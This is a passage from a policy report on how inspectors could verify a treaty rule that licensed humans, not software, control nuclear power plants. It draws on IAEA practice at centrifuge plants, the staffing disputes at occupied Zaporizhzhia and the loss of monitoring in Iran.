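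Even an honest state may warn the company about a visit. American law requires the government to pass on a notice of complementary access to the owner, operator or occupant of the location as soon as possible, according to Counsel Stack, a legal reference site. The United States is stricter about inspections by its own regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Under 10 CFR 50.70, a nuclear power plant's operator must ensure that its staff do not tell others on site that an NRC inspector has arrived, unless the inspector asks them to. A staffing treaty should include a similar ban that also covers officials. The ban would not stop a state that was helping the company to cheat, so the inspectorate should tell the state about a visit only when its inspectors are at the gate.

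### Unannounced visits to centrifuge halls

The nearest nuclear precedent is at plants that enrich uranium in gas centrifuges. The centrifuges stand in large halls, connected by pipes into groups called cascades. If a company rearranged the pipes, a plant that made reactor fuel could make weapons-grade uranium. Goldston, Walker and Glaser calculated in *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (2016) that a large commercial plant could produce 17 significant quantities a month after converting one-eighth of its capacity, if it started with ten days' stored product. Inspectors outside the hall could measure what went in and out, but they had to go inside to check the pipes, and the companies and their governments wanted to keep the centrifuge technology secret.

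In *Hexapartite Safeguards for Enrichment Plants*, an interview published by the American national laboratory PNNL, a former IAEA official recalled that the argument over access came to a head at Almelo in the Netherlands, when inspectors asked to enter the plant and were told they could not. According to Walker's *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (2017), disagreements of this kind had delayed a common approach for more than a decade.

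The project that resolved the dispute began in November 1980 and brought together the IAEA, Euratom (the European Community's nuclear inspectorate) and six countries with centrifuge technology: Australia, Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, the United States and West Germany. The three European partners, who enriched uranium jointly, struggled to agree even among themselves. Walker found that by late 1981 Britain and West Germany feared that the Dutch would make a separate deal for Almelo. After two and a half years, the project settled on *limited-frequency unannounced access*. *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* (Menzel, 1984) presented this as the best way to make inspections credible while protecting secrets and limiting the burden on companies.

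Inspectors notify the national authorities shortly before a visit, typically asking to enter the hall within two hours. *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009) puts the usual frequency at 4 to 14 visits a year. In the hall, inspectors look for rearranged pipes and for equipment that could feed in or remove uranium without their knowledge. They measure radiation from the pipes and wipe surfaces to collect particles. They also compare the hall with reference photographs, which usually stay at the plant in an enclosure that both the IAEA and the national authorities have sealed.

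Inspectors do not need to see inside the centrifuges, and plants seldom let them take gas samples in the hall. Some countries refuse visits at night, at weekends or on holidays. This refusal matters less for a centrifuge hall than it would for a control room, because if someone rearranges the pipes on a Saturday, inspectors can usually still see the change on Monday.

The IAEA calls the length of time that evidence remains detectable its *persistence time*, and uses it to calculate the chance that a visit will fall within that time. Suppose inspectors make 12 visits a year on random days. If rearranging pipes leaves visible traces for 30 days, the inspectors have about a 64% chance of visiting at least once while the traces remain. They would have a 1.1% chance of visiting during a particular eight-hour shift that was unstaffed.

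### How many visits a staffing rule would need

The formula that gave a sample of 45 shifts for the camera review also gives 45 live visits. If inspectors visit 45 of 1,095 shifts at random, each shift has a 95.9% chance of not being visited. If 55 shifts are unstaffed, the chance that inspectors miss all of them is about 0.959^55, or 10%, so they have a 90% chance of visiting at least one.

| Unstaffed shifts a year | Visits for 90% detection at one plant | Visits for 300 plants |
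|---|---|---|
| 55 (5%) | 45 | 13,500 |
| 11 (1%) | 207 | 62,100 |
| 1 | 986 | 295,800 |

The IAEA made nearly 3,000 field verifications worldwide in 2025, and even the first row would require more than four times as many. The numbers rise so steeply because inspectors have to check a large share of all shifts to find a few unstaffed ones, and nearly all shifts to find just one. This is a good reason to set the inspection goal at 55 unstaffed shifts, even though the rule would forbid even one.

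Visiting as often as nuclear inspectors do would not be nearly enough. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, or a little over two at each on average. Two random visits a year would have only a 10% chance of catching a company that left 55 shifts unstaffed. Making 4 to 14 visits, as inspectors do at centrifuge halls, would raise the chance to between 18% and 51%. Existing limits on inspectors' time would also be too low, because 45 visits by pairs of inspectors would take 90 person-days and the maximum at a reactor is 50.

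The number of inspectors required is less of a concern. Suppose each visit takes two working days, including travel and writing up, and an inspector works about 212 days a year. About 255 inspectors, working in pairs, could cover 300 plants, which is slightly fewer people than the IAEA's whole inspectorate. If they lived close enough to the plants to finish a visit in one day, about 130 would be enough. Two-thirds of the shifts would be in the evening or at night, which might make recruitment difficult.

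### When the formula is too optimistic

These figures depend on three assumptions, any of which could be wrong: the visits are random, the company has no warning, and an inspector who visits an unstaffed shift always recognises it.

Every shift should have the same 4.1% chance of a visit, including the shift straight after an inspection. Random visits sometimes come close together, which is inconvenient, and inspectors and their managers would naturally want to go somewhere else the day after a visit. If they always did, the company could leave its control room empty for a few days after each visit without being caught. A computer at headquarters should therefore pick the shifts at random. The inspectorate also could not tell the state roughly when to expect inspectors, as INFCIRC/153 provides.

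Recognising an unstaffed shift would be harder than it sounds. An inspector who finds the control-room operator's chair empty at 03:10 has not yet found a violation, because the operator may return at 03:18, within the 15 minutes allowed. To know whether the limit has been passed, the inspector needs the camera record of earlier absences. She also needs to check licences against faces and confirm that the consoles work. If inspectors recognised only half of the unstaffed shifts they visited, 45 visits would have a 68% chance of detecting the cheating instead of 90%, and they would need 90 visits to get back to 90%.

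The assumption about warning matters most. Two hours is short notice at a centrifuge plant, where someone would have to disconnect pipes, remove cylinders of uranium and clean up the traces, but it is plenty of time to fill a control room. The reference plant has about 26 qualified people, and a company that left all five posts empty could keep five of them on call at home, less than an hour away. When the notice came, the company would telephone them, and the inspectors would find five licensed people at working controls. The company could pass 45 such visits a year, or 207, without staffing any other shift.

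Even without notice of a visit, a company might be able to make an unstaffed control room look staffed if inspectors took long enough to get through the gate. Power stations have good reasons to check visitors' identities, give safety briefings and provide escorts. If these steps took half an hour, five operators asleep elsewhere on the site could be at their desks before the inspectors reached the control room. Inspectors should therefore complete the briefing and security checks once a year and carry a permanent pass. The treaty could set a limit of ten minutes from the gate to the control room and count a shift as unstaffed if the company exceeded the limit without a safety reason. It could also count a shift as unstaffed if the company refused to admit inspectors. Under IAEA safeguards, a refusal leads to a longer process. Goldston and colleagues expect that IAEA staff would first try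 to settle it on technical grounds, after which the Director General could contact the state's foreign minister and, as a last resort, call a meeting of the Board within hours.

Inspectors could also look for signs that operators had come in a hurry. If all five passed through the gate 40 minutes after the notice, in the middle of a shift, the company would have to explain why. The company might instead borrow operators from a neighbouring plant. The IAEA inspects facilities simultaneously or within a short time of each other to catch states that borrow nuclear material in this way. If two pairs of inspectors arrived at neighbouring plants in the same hour, they would find one plant short of operators.

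Counting staff through live visits would be expensive. If the inspectorate sampled recorded shifts instead, it could reduce live visits to perhaps four a year at each plant, or 1,200 a year for 300 plants. Inspectors could use those visits to compare faces with licences and test the cameras and controls.

### Looking for a second control room

An inspector in the declared control room cannot see whether a person or software is running the plant from another building. Complementary access would be most useful for checking this. While visiting the control room, inspectors could ask to see the administration block or a contractor's hut on two hours' notice, and look for consoles showing live plant data, computers wired to the control network, or an undeclared aerial.

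In two hours, the company could switch off the screens, delete an account or drive away with a laptop, but it usually couldn't remove a rack of servers and its cables without leaving a trace. Inspectors would therefore have a reasonable chance of finding a permanent second control room but a poor chance of finding an improvised one. Durst and colleagues recommend that designers of enrichment plants label or colour-code pipes and make their routes easy to follow, so that inspectors can trace them. Designers of a new power station could do the same with its data cables, and inspectors could keep reference photographs of the cables under joint seal.

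The list of permitted activities would have to change, because radiation detectors cannot find network connections. Inspectors would need to trace cables, read the settings of network equipment and detect radio transmissions. They might also want to see what happens when someone unplugs a suspicious cable, but they should ask the company to do it. INFCIRC/153 allows inspectors to request an operation, but forbids them to operate a facility or direct its staff. That rule is sensible for a power station, where unplugging the wrong cable could shut down the turbine. If the company refused on safety grounds, the inspectors could seal the cable at both ends and return during the next maintenance shutdown.

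A company could also put the second control room across the road. Under the Additional Protocol, the state draws the boundary of each site, although it must include installations in the same place that provide essential services. If the IAEA thinks a place outside the boundary may be functionally related to the site, it can ask about activities there and then ask for access. If the state cannot provide access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA by other means. For the reference plant, the equivalent places would be the company's head office, its suppliers' support centres and any data centre that exchanges data with the plant.

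None of these rights would apply to a server in a country that had not joined the treaty. Inspectors would have to find the plant's end of the connection, which they could do only if it was still in place when they arrived.

The company running the reference plant could also use maintenance as an excuse, reporting that its main control room was closed for refurbishment. Goldston and colleagues point out that an enrichment company could evade several kinds of monitoring by telling the IAEA that part of its plant was out of service for repairs, and that the agency would find it onerous to investigate every time. The declaration should name a backup control room in advance, with the same five posts and the same cameras, and inspectors should be free to go there instead.

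### Protecting secrets during a visit

Some of what inspectors saw would be confidential for legitimate reasons. A control room may display the company's offer prices for electricity, and a neighbouring office may contain a supplier's software or the plant's security plans. Under Article 7 of the Additional Protocol, a state can ask for "managed access" to protect commercial secrets, safety or physical security. Inspectors must still be able to do what is necessary for "credible assurance" that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

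At the reference plant, staff might cover a screen showing electricity prices while inspectors checked that the console beside it worked. Staff might also let an inspector follow a cable through a server room but not read the labels on other customers' machines. If inspectors needed to know only whether a computer could send commands to the plant, the company could run a test to show them without revealing the program.

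But preparing a room takes time, and in a control room the company could use that time to staff any empty posts. So the two sides should agree in advance what inspectors may see there, and the company should arrange the room so that an operator can blank the confidential screens with one switch. The company must not be able to blank the controls. Elsewhere on the site, a short delay would do less harm if an inspector could stand at the door and watch for anyone carrying equipment out.

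### Inspectors who live at the plant

Inspectors stationed permanently at a site do not need to arrive unannounced. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of ground-launched missiles, allowed each side to keep up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's missile plants. American inspectors monitored a plant at Votkinsk, east of Moscow, and Soviet inspectors monitored one at Magna, Utah. The monitoring continued around the clock until 2001. Votkinsk was a particular concern because it assembled the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile with a stage that looked much like part of the banned SS-20.

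These inspectors worked at the gates and along the perimeter, not inside the production buildings. They could concentrate on vehicles and containers large enough to hold the banned missiles or their stages. An inspector at the door of a control building could similarly count licensed people in and out. But a resident inspector would have to be able to go inside, because the commands that mattered might reach the plant without passing through the door.

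Keeping one inspector in the control room at all times would take at least six people per plant, or 1,800 for 300 plants, nearly seven times the IAEA's inspectorate. The NRC uses fewer people. Since the late 1970s, it has posted resident inspectors at American nuclear plants, usually at least two to a site, who do not watch every shift. Under 10 CFR 50.70, they have the same immediate access as the plant's own employees. Two residents at each of 300 plants would make 600 inspectors. Each pair could check 45 random shifts a year and spend most of their time on work that visiting inspectors would struggle to fit in, such as watching technicians open sealed cabinets and checking for changes in the network settings.

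Residents would have their own weaknesses. Plant staff would notice when the inspectors went home, so the inspectors would have to return at odd hours. They might also become too friendly with the people they were checking. The NRC has traditionally limited this risk by moving its inspectors after no more than seven years. Governments might see resident inspectors as spies with a permanent view of the electricity supply. The INF arrangement was easier to accept because it was reciprocal, with one plant on each side. A state with 100 power stations might resist hosting 200 foreign inspectors if it could place only six of its own in a neighbour's three stations.

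The main advantage of stationing inspectors at a site is that they would see ordinary work. A company can prepare for a visit of a few hours, but it would find it much harder to deceive an inspector for months if that inspector knew the staff and turned up at night. IAEA staff have done similar work since 2022 at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, which Russian forces occupy.

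## Judging whether the people present are in charge: Zaporizhzhia since 2022

For more than four years, IAEA staff at Zaporizhzhia have tried to determine whether enough qualified people run the plant, which is on the front line. Russian forces seized it in March 2022, and IAEA Director General Rafael Mariano Grossi visited that September and set up a permanent mission. The IAEA (2023) marked the mission's first anniversary the day after its tenth change of team, when staff again crossed the front line.

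The IAEA's staffing work at Zaporizhzhia is part of a safety and security mission, not safeguards. *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (IAEA, 2025) states that the mission aims to help reduce the risk of a nuclear accident. Safeguards agreements cover nuclear material, not operators' competence, so in practice the team can ask about staff only when whoever controls the plant allows it.

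World Nuclear News reported in *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026) that all six reactors were also in cold shutdown in late November 2026. The operators' main job in that state is to keep the fuel cool, and they make few of the decisions that a working power station needs. The case is therefore better evidence about access to staff than about how to judge people who are running a plant.

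### What the team could check

The mission is small, with no more than 14 IAEA staff covering all five of Ukraine's nuclear sites in August 2025. That summer, staff at Zaporizhzhia walked through all six main control rooms several times and found at least three authorised people in each.

The IAEA's *Update 211* (2024) reports that the team watched Russia's nuclear regulator inspect operators' authorisations in three of the control rooms in February 2024. The team learned that new Russian rules set a minimum of three people in the control room of a unit in cold shutdown and four for a unit in hot shutdown, which is kept warm enough to supply steam, and confirmed that all three rooms complied. An inspectorate could make the same check at the reference plant, but at Zaporizhzhia the occupying power had set the minimum.

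That week the team also watched operators practise on simulators for units other than their own. The plant was extending their authorisations to all six reactors. Previously, one type of licence covered units 1 to 4 and another covered units 5 and 6. Broader authorisations let the same people cover more reactors, so they can remove a staff shortage on paper without new hires. The extra training might have justified the change, but a visitor could hardly judge that from one simulator session. The training centre had 119 of its original 260 instructors.

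In May 2024 the IAEA team observed an emergency drill in which staff dealt with a simulated pipe break at one of the cooling ponds. The team thought the staff responded effectively. A drill is better evidence of competence than a headcount because people have to act, although the plant's managers can normally choose the day, the crew and the scenario.

The managers also supplied staff totals, which are hard to compare. Energoatom (2026), Ukraine's state nuclear company, says about 11,000 people worked at the plant before the occupation. Nuclear Engineering International reported that in spring 2023 slightly more than 3,000 had contracts with Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear corporation, and roughly 1,000 still worked there under Energoatom contracts. By May 2024 the plant's managers were telling the IAEA that it had about 5,000 staff and 800 open positions.

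A year later the IAEA (2025) told its Board that the plant had an average of about 2,100 staff on working days and 300 at weekends. These figures are probably for people on site rather than on the payroll, so they do not show that the workforce had more than halved. Between 100 and 150 people from Russian plants were filling vacancies in rotation. The plant was also moving some maintenance staff to outside companies, which would reduce its headcount even if the same people kept doing the same work.

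### What the team could not ask

In May 2024 the plant said it had enough authorised operators for reactors that were shut down. The IAEA could not confirm this because the plant would not let the agency's experts talk freely to control-room staff. The IAEA said this restriction affected its ability to assess the staff's knowledge and experience independently.

Access to staff improved slowly. Ukrinform's *IAEA reports presence of Russian armed troops, military equipment* summarises an IAEA report on the summer of 2024, when the team could sometimes ask operators about their authorisations and experience but usually met restrictions. By the summer of 2025 the team could often discuss staffing and the plant's technical condition with employees, though security personnel sometimes prevented open discussion. In September 2026 the *EU Statement on Agenda item 7* (2026) still called on Russia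 to give the agency unrestricted access to personnel.

Frequent conversations with operators are weaker evidence than they seem when guards supervise them. If guards can stop a conversation, inspectors will have only the conversations the guards don't mind, and an operator who can see a guard will choose her words with the guard in mind. An inspector may therefore learn less from ten supervised conversations than from one in private.

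### Whose licences count

In April 2026, Energoatom said that only 22 of the 159 licensed specialists who had worked at the plant before the full-scale war remained, far below a safe level, and that only such specialists were authorised to operate the reactors directly. Kyiv Independent's *Loss of specialists at occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant 'not a major issue'* (2026) reports Grossi's reply that the plant was "adequately staffed, considering it is in cold shutdown".

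A rough calculation helps explain how they could differ so widely. Six control rooms with three people each have 18 posts to fill around the clock, or 157,680 post-hours a year. If each person spends 1,700 hours a year at a post, as at the reference plant, that takes 93 people. Energoatom's 22 could fill about four posts. If the plant was still keeping three authorised people in each room, most of those people must have held authorisations that Ukraine does not recognise.

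Energoatom rejects those authorisations. It says that the occupation authorities barred its last qualified staff in February 2024, that people who refused Rosatom contracts lost their passes, and that many of the replacements lack the necessary education and experience. It also considers every Russian appointment void. In July 2026 Rosatom announced that a drone had killed the plant's chief engineer, Alexander Yakovlev. Energoatom responded that Yakovlev had never held the post lawfully and that the real chief engineer was Denys Martynenko. An inspector checking names against a list of authorised staff would first have had to choose between the Russian and Ukrainian lists.

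The dispute is also about how many staff a plant in shutdown needs. In November 2023 the Russian-installed regional governor said that about 3,500 people were enough to keep the plant safe while it supplied only itself, compared with 11,500 in full operation, according to World Nuclear News' *Staff levels at Zaporizhzhia in spotlight*. ENSREG and WENRA, two groups of European nuclear regulators, agreed with the IAEA in their *Statement on the safety of the Ukraine’s civil nuclear installations* (2026) that the plant was not ready to return to normal operation. Their reasons include cooling water, power supply, overdue maintenance and the availability of qualified staff. Their conclusion is compatible with Grossi's view, since a crew can be large enough to cool fuel but too small to run six reactors.

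Grossi said he was considering nuclear safety and leaving politics aside, but Ukraine did not accept that the two could be separated. When he reportedly said that Russia was managing the plant "professionally", a Ukrainian representative called such statements an attempt to whitewash the aggressor, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine urges IAEA leadership not to side with Russia*. By October 2026, Ukraine was saying that the plant was short of diesel and staff (Zoria, 2026, *Nuclear safety risk grows*).

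The sample obligation for the reference plant would have the same problem, because it requires a licence without specifying which body must issue it. The declaration should name the licensing body and state what happens if control of the territory changes. It should also set a minimum crew for each operating state, with evidence of which state the plant is in. Otherwise a company could report a long maintenance shutdown, send most of its operators home and let software run the plant.

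### Freedom from undue pressure

The IAEA assesses nuclear sites in Ukraine against seven "pillars" of safety and security in wartime, which Grossi first set out in March 2022. The third pillar, quoted in the IAEA's *Update 348* (2026), requires that operating staff be able to do their duties and have "the capacity to make decisions free of undue pressure".

This is close to a test of control because it concerns decisions, whereas a roster or a licence concerns the person who might make them. Under the sample obligation, an operator must be able to refuse or stop an action as well as carry it out. An operator who would go to prison for pressing a working stop button cannot meaningfully refuse.

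Energoatom says that staff at Zaporizhzhia faced pressure, sometimes physical, to sign Rosatom contracts, and that at least one was beaten to death in a police station after refusing to cooperate. It has documented 14 employees in long-term detention, ten of them with sentences of five to 25 years. Truth Hounds, a Ukrainian human rights group, says Russia has illegally detained at least 78 power plant employees. Grossi said that he raises cases with Moscow whenever Ukraine asks, with mixed results.

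The agency applies the same pillar to danger from the war. World Nuclear News' *IAEA condemns reported killing of chief engineer at Zaporizhzhia NPP* (2026) reports that in July 2026, after drone attacks on Enerhodar, the town where many of the staff live, Grossi said the added pressure on them and their families was directly relevant to the pillar. Katola (2026), in *Drone kills Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant electrician on his way to work*, reported that by 10 November the agency's record listed three deaths among plant staff since 29 October, one of them only alleged by Russian officials. Fear of drones may make an operator decide badly, but a human-operation requirement is mainly concerned with whether somebody else is deciding for her, which may be the case if she fears her employer or the police.

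At a power station in peacetime, the pressure would probably be milder and harder to see. A manager may properly tell an operator to raise output, so the treaty would have to define undue pressure. A workable definition would be any penalty for refusing a software proposal, or any reward for accepting one. For example, the company might require a written explanation for every refusal but not for approvals, or rank operators by how closely they follow the software. Even without threats, most operators would click "approve" by the end of a long night. Inspectors could read the forms and the bonus scheme, then check what had happened to the operators who refused most often.

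### Interviewing operators at the reference plant

Inspectors would learn about most other kinds of pressure only if operators told them. The design proposed here has four parts, each addressing a weakness that is visible at Zaporizhzhia or easy to foresee.

Inspectors should interview operators in private, away from the control room, with no manager, guard or company lawyer present. The inspectorate should bring its own interpreter. An operator could bring a colleague or union representative if she chose that person herself. A 40-minute interview during a shift would break the 15-minute limit on absences, so inspectors should interview people who have just finished a shift, and the company should pay them for the time.

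The inspectorate should decide on arrival whom to interview. The simplest rule is to interview all five people coming off the shift, which would take two inspectors working separately about two hours. With four random visits a year, each of the 26 operators would have about a 57% chance of being interviewed at least once.

**Protection from reprisal.** If inspectors interview the whole crew, the company cannot tell who complained. The treaty should also forbid punishing anyone for what they tell inspectors, and the inspectorate should follow up with anyone who loses their job or licence in the next two years. These measures would do little against a state that arrests operators. In such a state, inspectors should give little weight to an absence of complaints and should look for former operators living abroad. Energoatom says that licensed staff from Zaporizhzhia now work for it in territory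 that Ukraine controls. They could describe how the plant used to run and how they were made to leave, but not how it runs now.

Operators can rehearse answers to general questions about safety, so inspectors should ask questions whose answers they can check. They should choose a recent event from their own sensor data, ask the operator what she did and why, and only then request the company's command log. If they asked for the log first, the company would know which event to coach her on.

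The power cut at Zaporizhzhia on 25 November 2026 would have been a good subject for an inspector's questions. Four emergency generators started automatically, and the plant later shut down two to save fuel. It also switched off the heating on site and stopped all the pumps that remove heat from the reactors, which it would have to restart from time to time as the coolant warmed up. The inspector could have asked who decided to stop the pumps, what temperature would make the operators restart them, and whether anyone had objected, then checked part of the answer against the temperature records.

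Honest people forget things, particularly routine ones. If the crew of the reference plant gives 30 commands a shift, they won't remember each one. Inspectors should ask about unusual events within a few days and put the same questions to two members of the crew separately. Small differences between their accounts would be normal, but identical wording would suggest a script.

### The operator who approves everything

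Suppose an operator at the reference plant accepts every proposal the software makes because it is nearly always right. She is at her post, holds a valid licence and knows the plant well, and nobody has threatened her. She would pass every check that the IAEA has used or asked for at Zaporizhzhia.

| Evidence | What it can show | Why she would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | A person was at the controls | She was there for the whole shift |
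| Licence | A recognised body once found her competent | She is competent |
| Private interview | She understands the plant, remembers recent events and reports no threats | She read the software's reasons before approving, and can repeat them honestly |

The interview fails here if the software displays a good explanation with each proposal. The operator can learn from the explanation, and her account will then match the log because both are true. She may sincerely believe that she made the decision.

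Inspectors could look at how often an operator refuses the software's proposals, but this becomes less informative as the software improves. The reference plant's operators give 32,850 commands a year. If each began as a software proposal and one proposal in 200 was wrong, a careful crew would refuse about 164 a year, and a crew that refused none would look suspicious. If only one in 10,000 was wrong, the crew would have about three to refuse, and more than 20 of the 26 operators could check carefully all year and find no wrong proposals.

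A better test would be for inspectors to mix faulty proposals with sound ones in a simulator and see which the operators rejected. If the operators caught all 20 faulty proposals in a session, inspectors could be 95% confident that the operators would miss fewer than about 14% of similar proposals under the same conditions. But people are more alert when they know someone is testing them, so a good result would show that operators can catch faulty proposals without showing that they usually do so on a night shift.

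The inspectorate could test operators' habits by inserting faulty proposals during ordinary shifts, much as airports test baggage screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-ray pictures. The proposals would have to be minor, such as a slightly wrong output target, and a separate device would have to block the command if the operator approved it. The nuclear or electricity regulator might still reasonably refuse to allow the tests, because the blocking device could fail. The company might also recognise the test proposals and warn its staff.

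A simpler safeguard is available for the most important decisions, such as restarting the plant or disabling a protection system. The operator could record what she intends to do and why before seeing the software's proposal. That would be too slow for 30 routine commands a shift, but restarts are rare. Inspectors could compare what she recorded with the final command. If she changed her mind every time the software proposed something different, they would know that the software was making the decisions.

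## Recovering after monitoring has been interrupted: Iran since 2021

Inspectors can use seals, cameras, sensors and interviews only while the state allows it. Iran has cut back the IAEA's monitoring in stages since February 2021, and military attacks have interrupted it further. The agency has had to work out what knowledge it could recover and what was permanently lost. An inspectorate checking a staffing rule would have to do the same after any serious dispute.

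### How continuity of knowledge works

Suppose inspectors visit a store of 100 cylinders of enriched uranium. They weigh each cylinder, measure the enrichment of its contents, seal its valve and point two cameras at the store. Three months later they return to check the seals and review the pictures. If the seals are intact and no picture shows anyone moving a cylinder, the original measurements still hold. The inspectors might re-measure a few cylinders as a precaution, but they don't have to re-measure all 100.

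How much inspectors must redo after a gap in monitoring depends on what failed. If one seal is broken, they re-measure that cylinder. If the cameras stopped but the seals held, the seals may be enough. If both failed, inspectors have to identify, weigh and measure all 100 cylinders, because someone could have swapped one for a dummy or removed part of its contents. They then know what is in the store and can start a new record, but they still don't know what happened during the gap.

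The IAEA also uses continuous recording to follow production. A camera in a workshop that makes centrifuge parts lets inspectors check how many the workers finish. If the camera stops for six months, inspectors can search for the parts made in that time, but they don't know how many to look for.

### Recordings that stayed in Iran

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, Iran limited its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. It also let the IAEA monitor much more than its safeguards agreement required. The United States left the deal in 2018. Iran began dropping its commitments in May 2019, and on 23 February 2021 it ended the extra monitoring and stopped applying the Additional Protocol.

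Two days earlier, Iran and the IAEA had agreed on a stopgap under which the agency's cameras and instruments would keep recording, but the data would stay in Iran under IAEA seal. Inspectors could service the equipment every three months without seeing what it had recorded. According to the Arms Control Association, the agency would get the data only if the parties restored the 2015 deal. Iran could therefore withhold information during the dispute, while the agency kept a chance of filling the gap in its records later.

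The first loss was at a workshop in Karaj, near Tehran, that made centrifuge parts. Iran removed the agency's four cameras there in June 2021, after what it described as a drone attack. Inspectors did not see the cameras until 4 September, when they found one destroyed, another badly damaged and two apparently intact. Bloomberg (2021) reported that the destroyed camera's recording unit and storage device were missing. Iran let the agency install replacements in December, but inspectors could not rule out that the workshop had made parts in the meantime.

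In June 2022 Iran told the agency to remove all the equipment it had installed to monitor the deal. Inspectors took out 27 cameras, an instrument that measured enrichment at Natanz, and a flow meter at a heavy water plant, and left them in Iran under seal. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022), the agency might still be able to check Iran's declarations if it could reinstall the equipment within three to four weeks.

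A short gap in monitoring is probably tolerable because a workshop can make only a limited amount in that time. If earlier recordings showed workers finishing 20 centrifuge rotors a week, inspectors could assume that the workshop made about 80 during a four-week gap, plus a margin for faster work. After three years the same method would give more than 3,000, and by then the workshop might have expanded or moved.

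By early September the interruption had lasted more than 12 weeks. The IAEA (2022) said that recovery would require Iran to provide all the related records and inspectors to confirm that they were consistent. The agency would also need additional safeguards measures and would have to establish whether the stored recordings were complete and accurate. Even then, it expected "considerable challenges" in confirming that Iran's declared centrifuges and heavy water were consistent with the situation before February 2021. The Institute for Science and International Security (2022), an American research group, added that reviewing the footage would be an enormous task.

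Iran never returned to the deal, so the condition for releasing the recordings was never met. In May 2025 the IAEA concluded that it had lost continuity of knowledge about the production and current inventory of centrifuges, their main parts, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, and that "it will not be possible to restore" that continuity (IAEA, 2025).

### The uranium after June 2025

Until June 2025, inspectors still had regular access to Iran's enriched uranium, which its basic safeguards agreement covers. They therefore had a good starting measurement when Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June. The agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% that day. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it, and the agency estimated the rest from information Iran provided and the plants' operating records. At 60% enrichment, the total contains about 265 kg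 of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

The United States bombed three of the sites on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. At the end of July, the agency reminded Iran that it aims to detect any diversion of highly enriched uranium within one month, so verification was already overdue.

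In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA signed an agreement in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), by late February 2026 inspectors had visited every undamaged facility at least once, except a power plant in early construction. They did not enter any of the bombed facilities. Iran ended the Cairo agreement on 20 November 2025, the day the IAEA's Board of Governors adopted a resolution on Iran's programme.

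On 29 January 2026 the IAEA wrote to Iran that, without access to the affected facilities and reports on them, it could not conclude that Iran had diverted none of its declared material. Iran replied on 2 February that attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards legally untenable and impracticable. The next day Director General Grossi answered that Iran could not make its cooperation conditional on the removal of perceived threats.

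That same week, the agency told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched up to 20% and 60%. The images could not show what the vehicles carried. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the agency stopped its inspections a second time.

In June the IAEA inspected the Bushehr nuclear power plant, which runs on low-enriched fuel. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran* reports that Grossi understood the current US-Iranian deal to require access for inspectors, while Tehran insisted that key sites would stay closed until a final deal. The Board referred Iran to the Security Council in September, and Grossi asked for immediate access when he spoke there in October.

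On 13 November the agency reported that it did not know the exact location of the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant, its status, or whether it contained nuclear material. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) explains that Iran had declared the plant on 12 June 2025 and that inspectors had planned to visit on the day the bombing began. Diplomats believe the plant is in the Isfahan tunnels. Inspectors have never seen it, so they have no earlier measurements to compare with new ones. Iran had also stopped applying a rule that would have required it to send design information as soon as it decided to build the plant.

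### Who is responsible for the gap

Iran told the agency in November that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening further attacks, particularly on nuclear facilities. According to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), Iran also said it was committed to resuming full safeguards when conditions allowed. It objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and stressed that the agency must keep what it learned confidential.

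The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at the Board's meeting on 19 November. They argued that no current technical reason kept inspectors from reaching the bombed sites (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). In September the same governments had acknowledged that safety concerns had affected inspections, but said that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances (UK government, 2026, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*).

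The attacks explain the first weeks of the gap in knowledge about the uranium, when the agency itself withdrew its inspectors, but not the loss of knowledge about centrifuges, which the agency had called permanent two weeks before the attacks began. The Western reply is strong on the law and on whether inspectors could work safely. It does not address Iran's fear that someone will use information about its nuclear sites to choose targets, and settling the argument would not restore any of the missing records.

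### What inspectors could still measure

The agency plans to get a report from Iran on what happened to the uranium, then verify it. Inspectors would have to find the cylinders, some of which may lie under rubble, and weigh and measure them. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so radioactive decay during the delay won't affect the result.

If inspectors found 400 kg of the most highly enriched material, 40.9 kg would be unaccounted for. The missing material would contain about 24.5 kg of uranium-235, just under one significant quantity. Iran might say that the bombing had destroyed the cylinders holding it, and inspectors would need to look for residue or wreckage to check the claim.

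Finding all 440.9 kg would still leave doubt about production during the gap. Iran estimated that between 15 May and 20 August 2022, two groups of up to 164 centrifuges together produced 18.5 kg of uranium hexafluoride gas enriched up to 60%. This gas contains about 7.5 kg of uranium-235. If a hidden hall had run the same equipment from June 2025 to November 2026, fed with uranium already enriched to 5%, it could have made about 40 kg of uranium-235, or 1.6 significant quantities. Inspectors would find this hard to rule out because they don't know how many centrifuges Iran has, but the calculation is not evidence that it happened.

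| What inspectors need to know | What remains after a gap | What they could recover |
|---|---|---|
| How much declared uranium Iran has | The uranium, unless someone moved, used or destroyed it | The present amount, by measuring it again |
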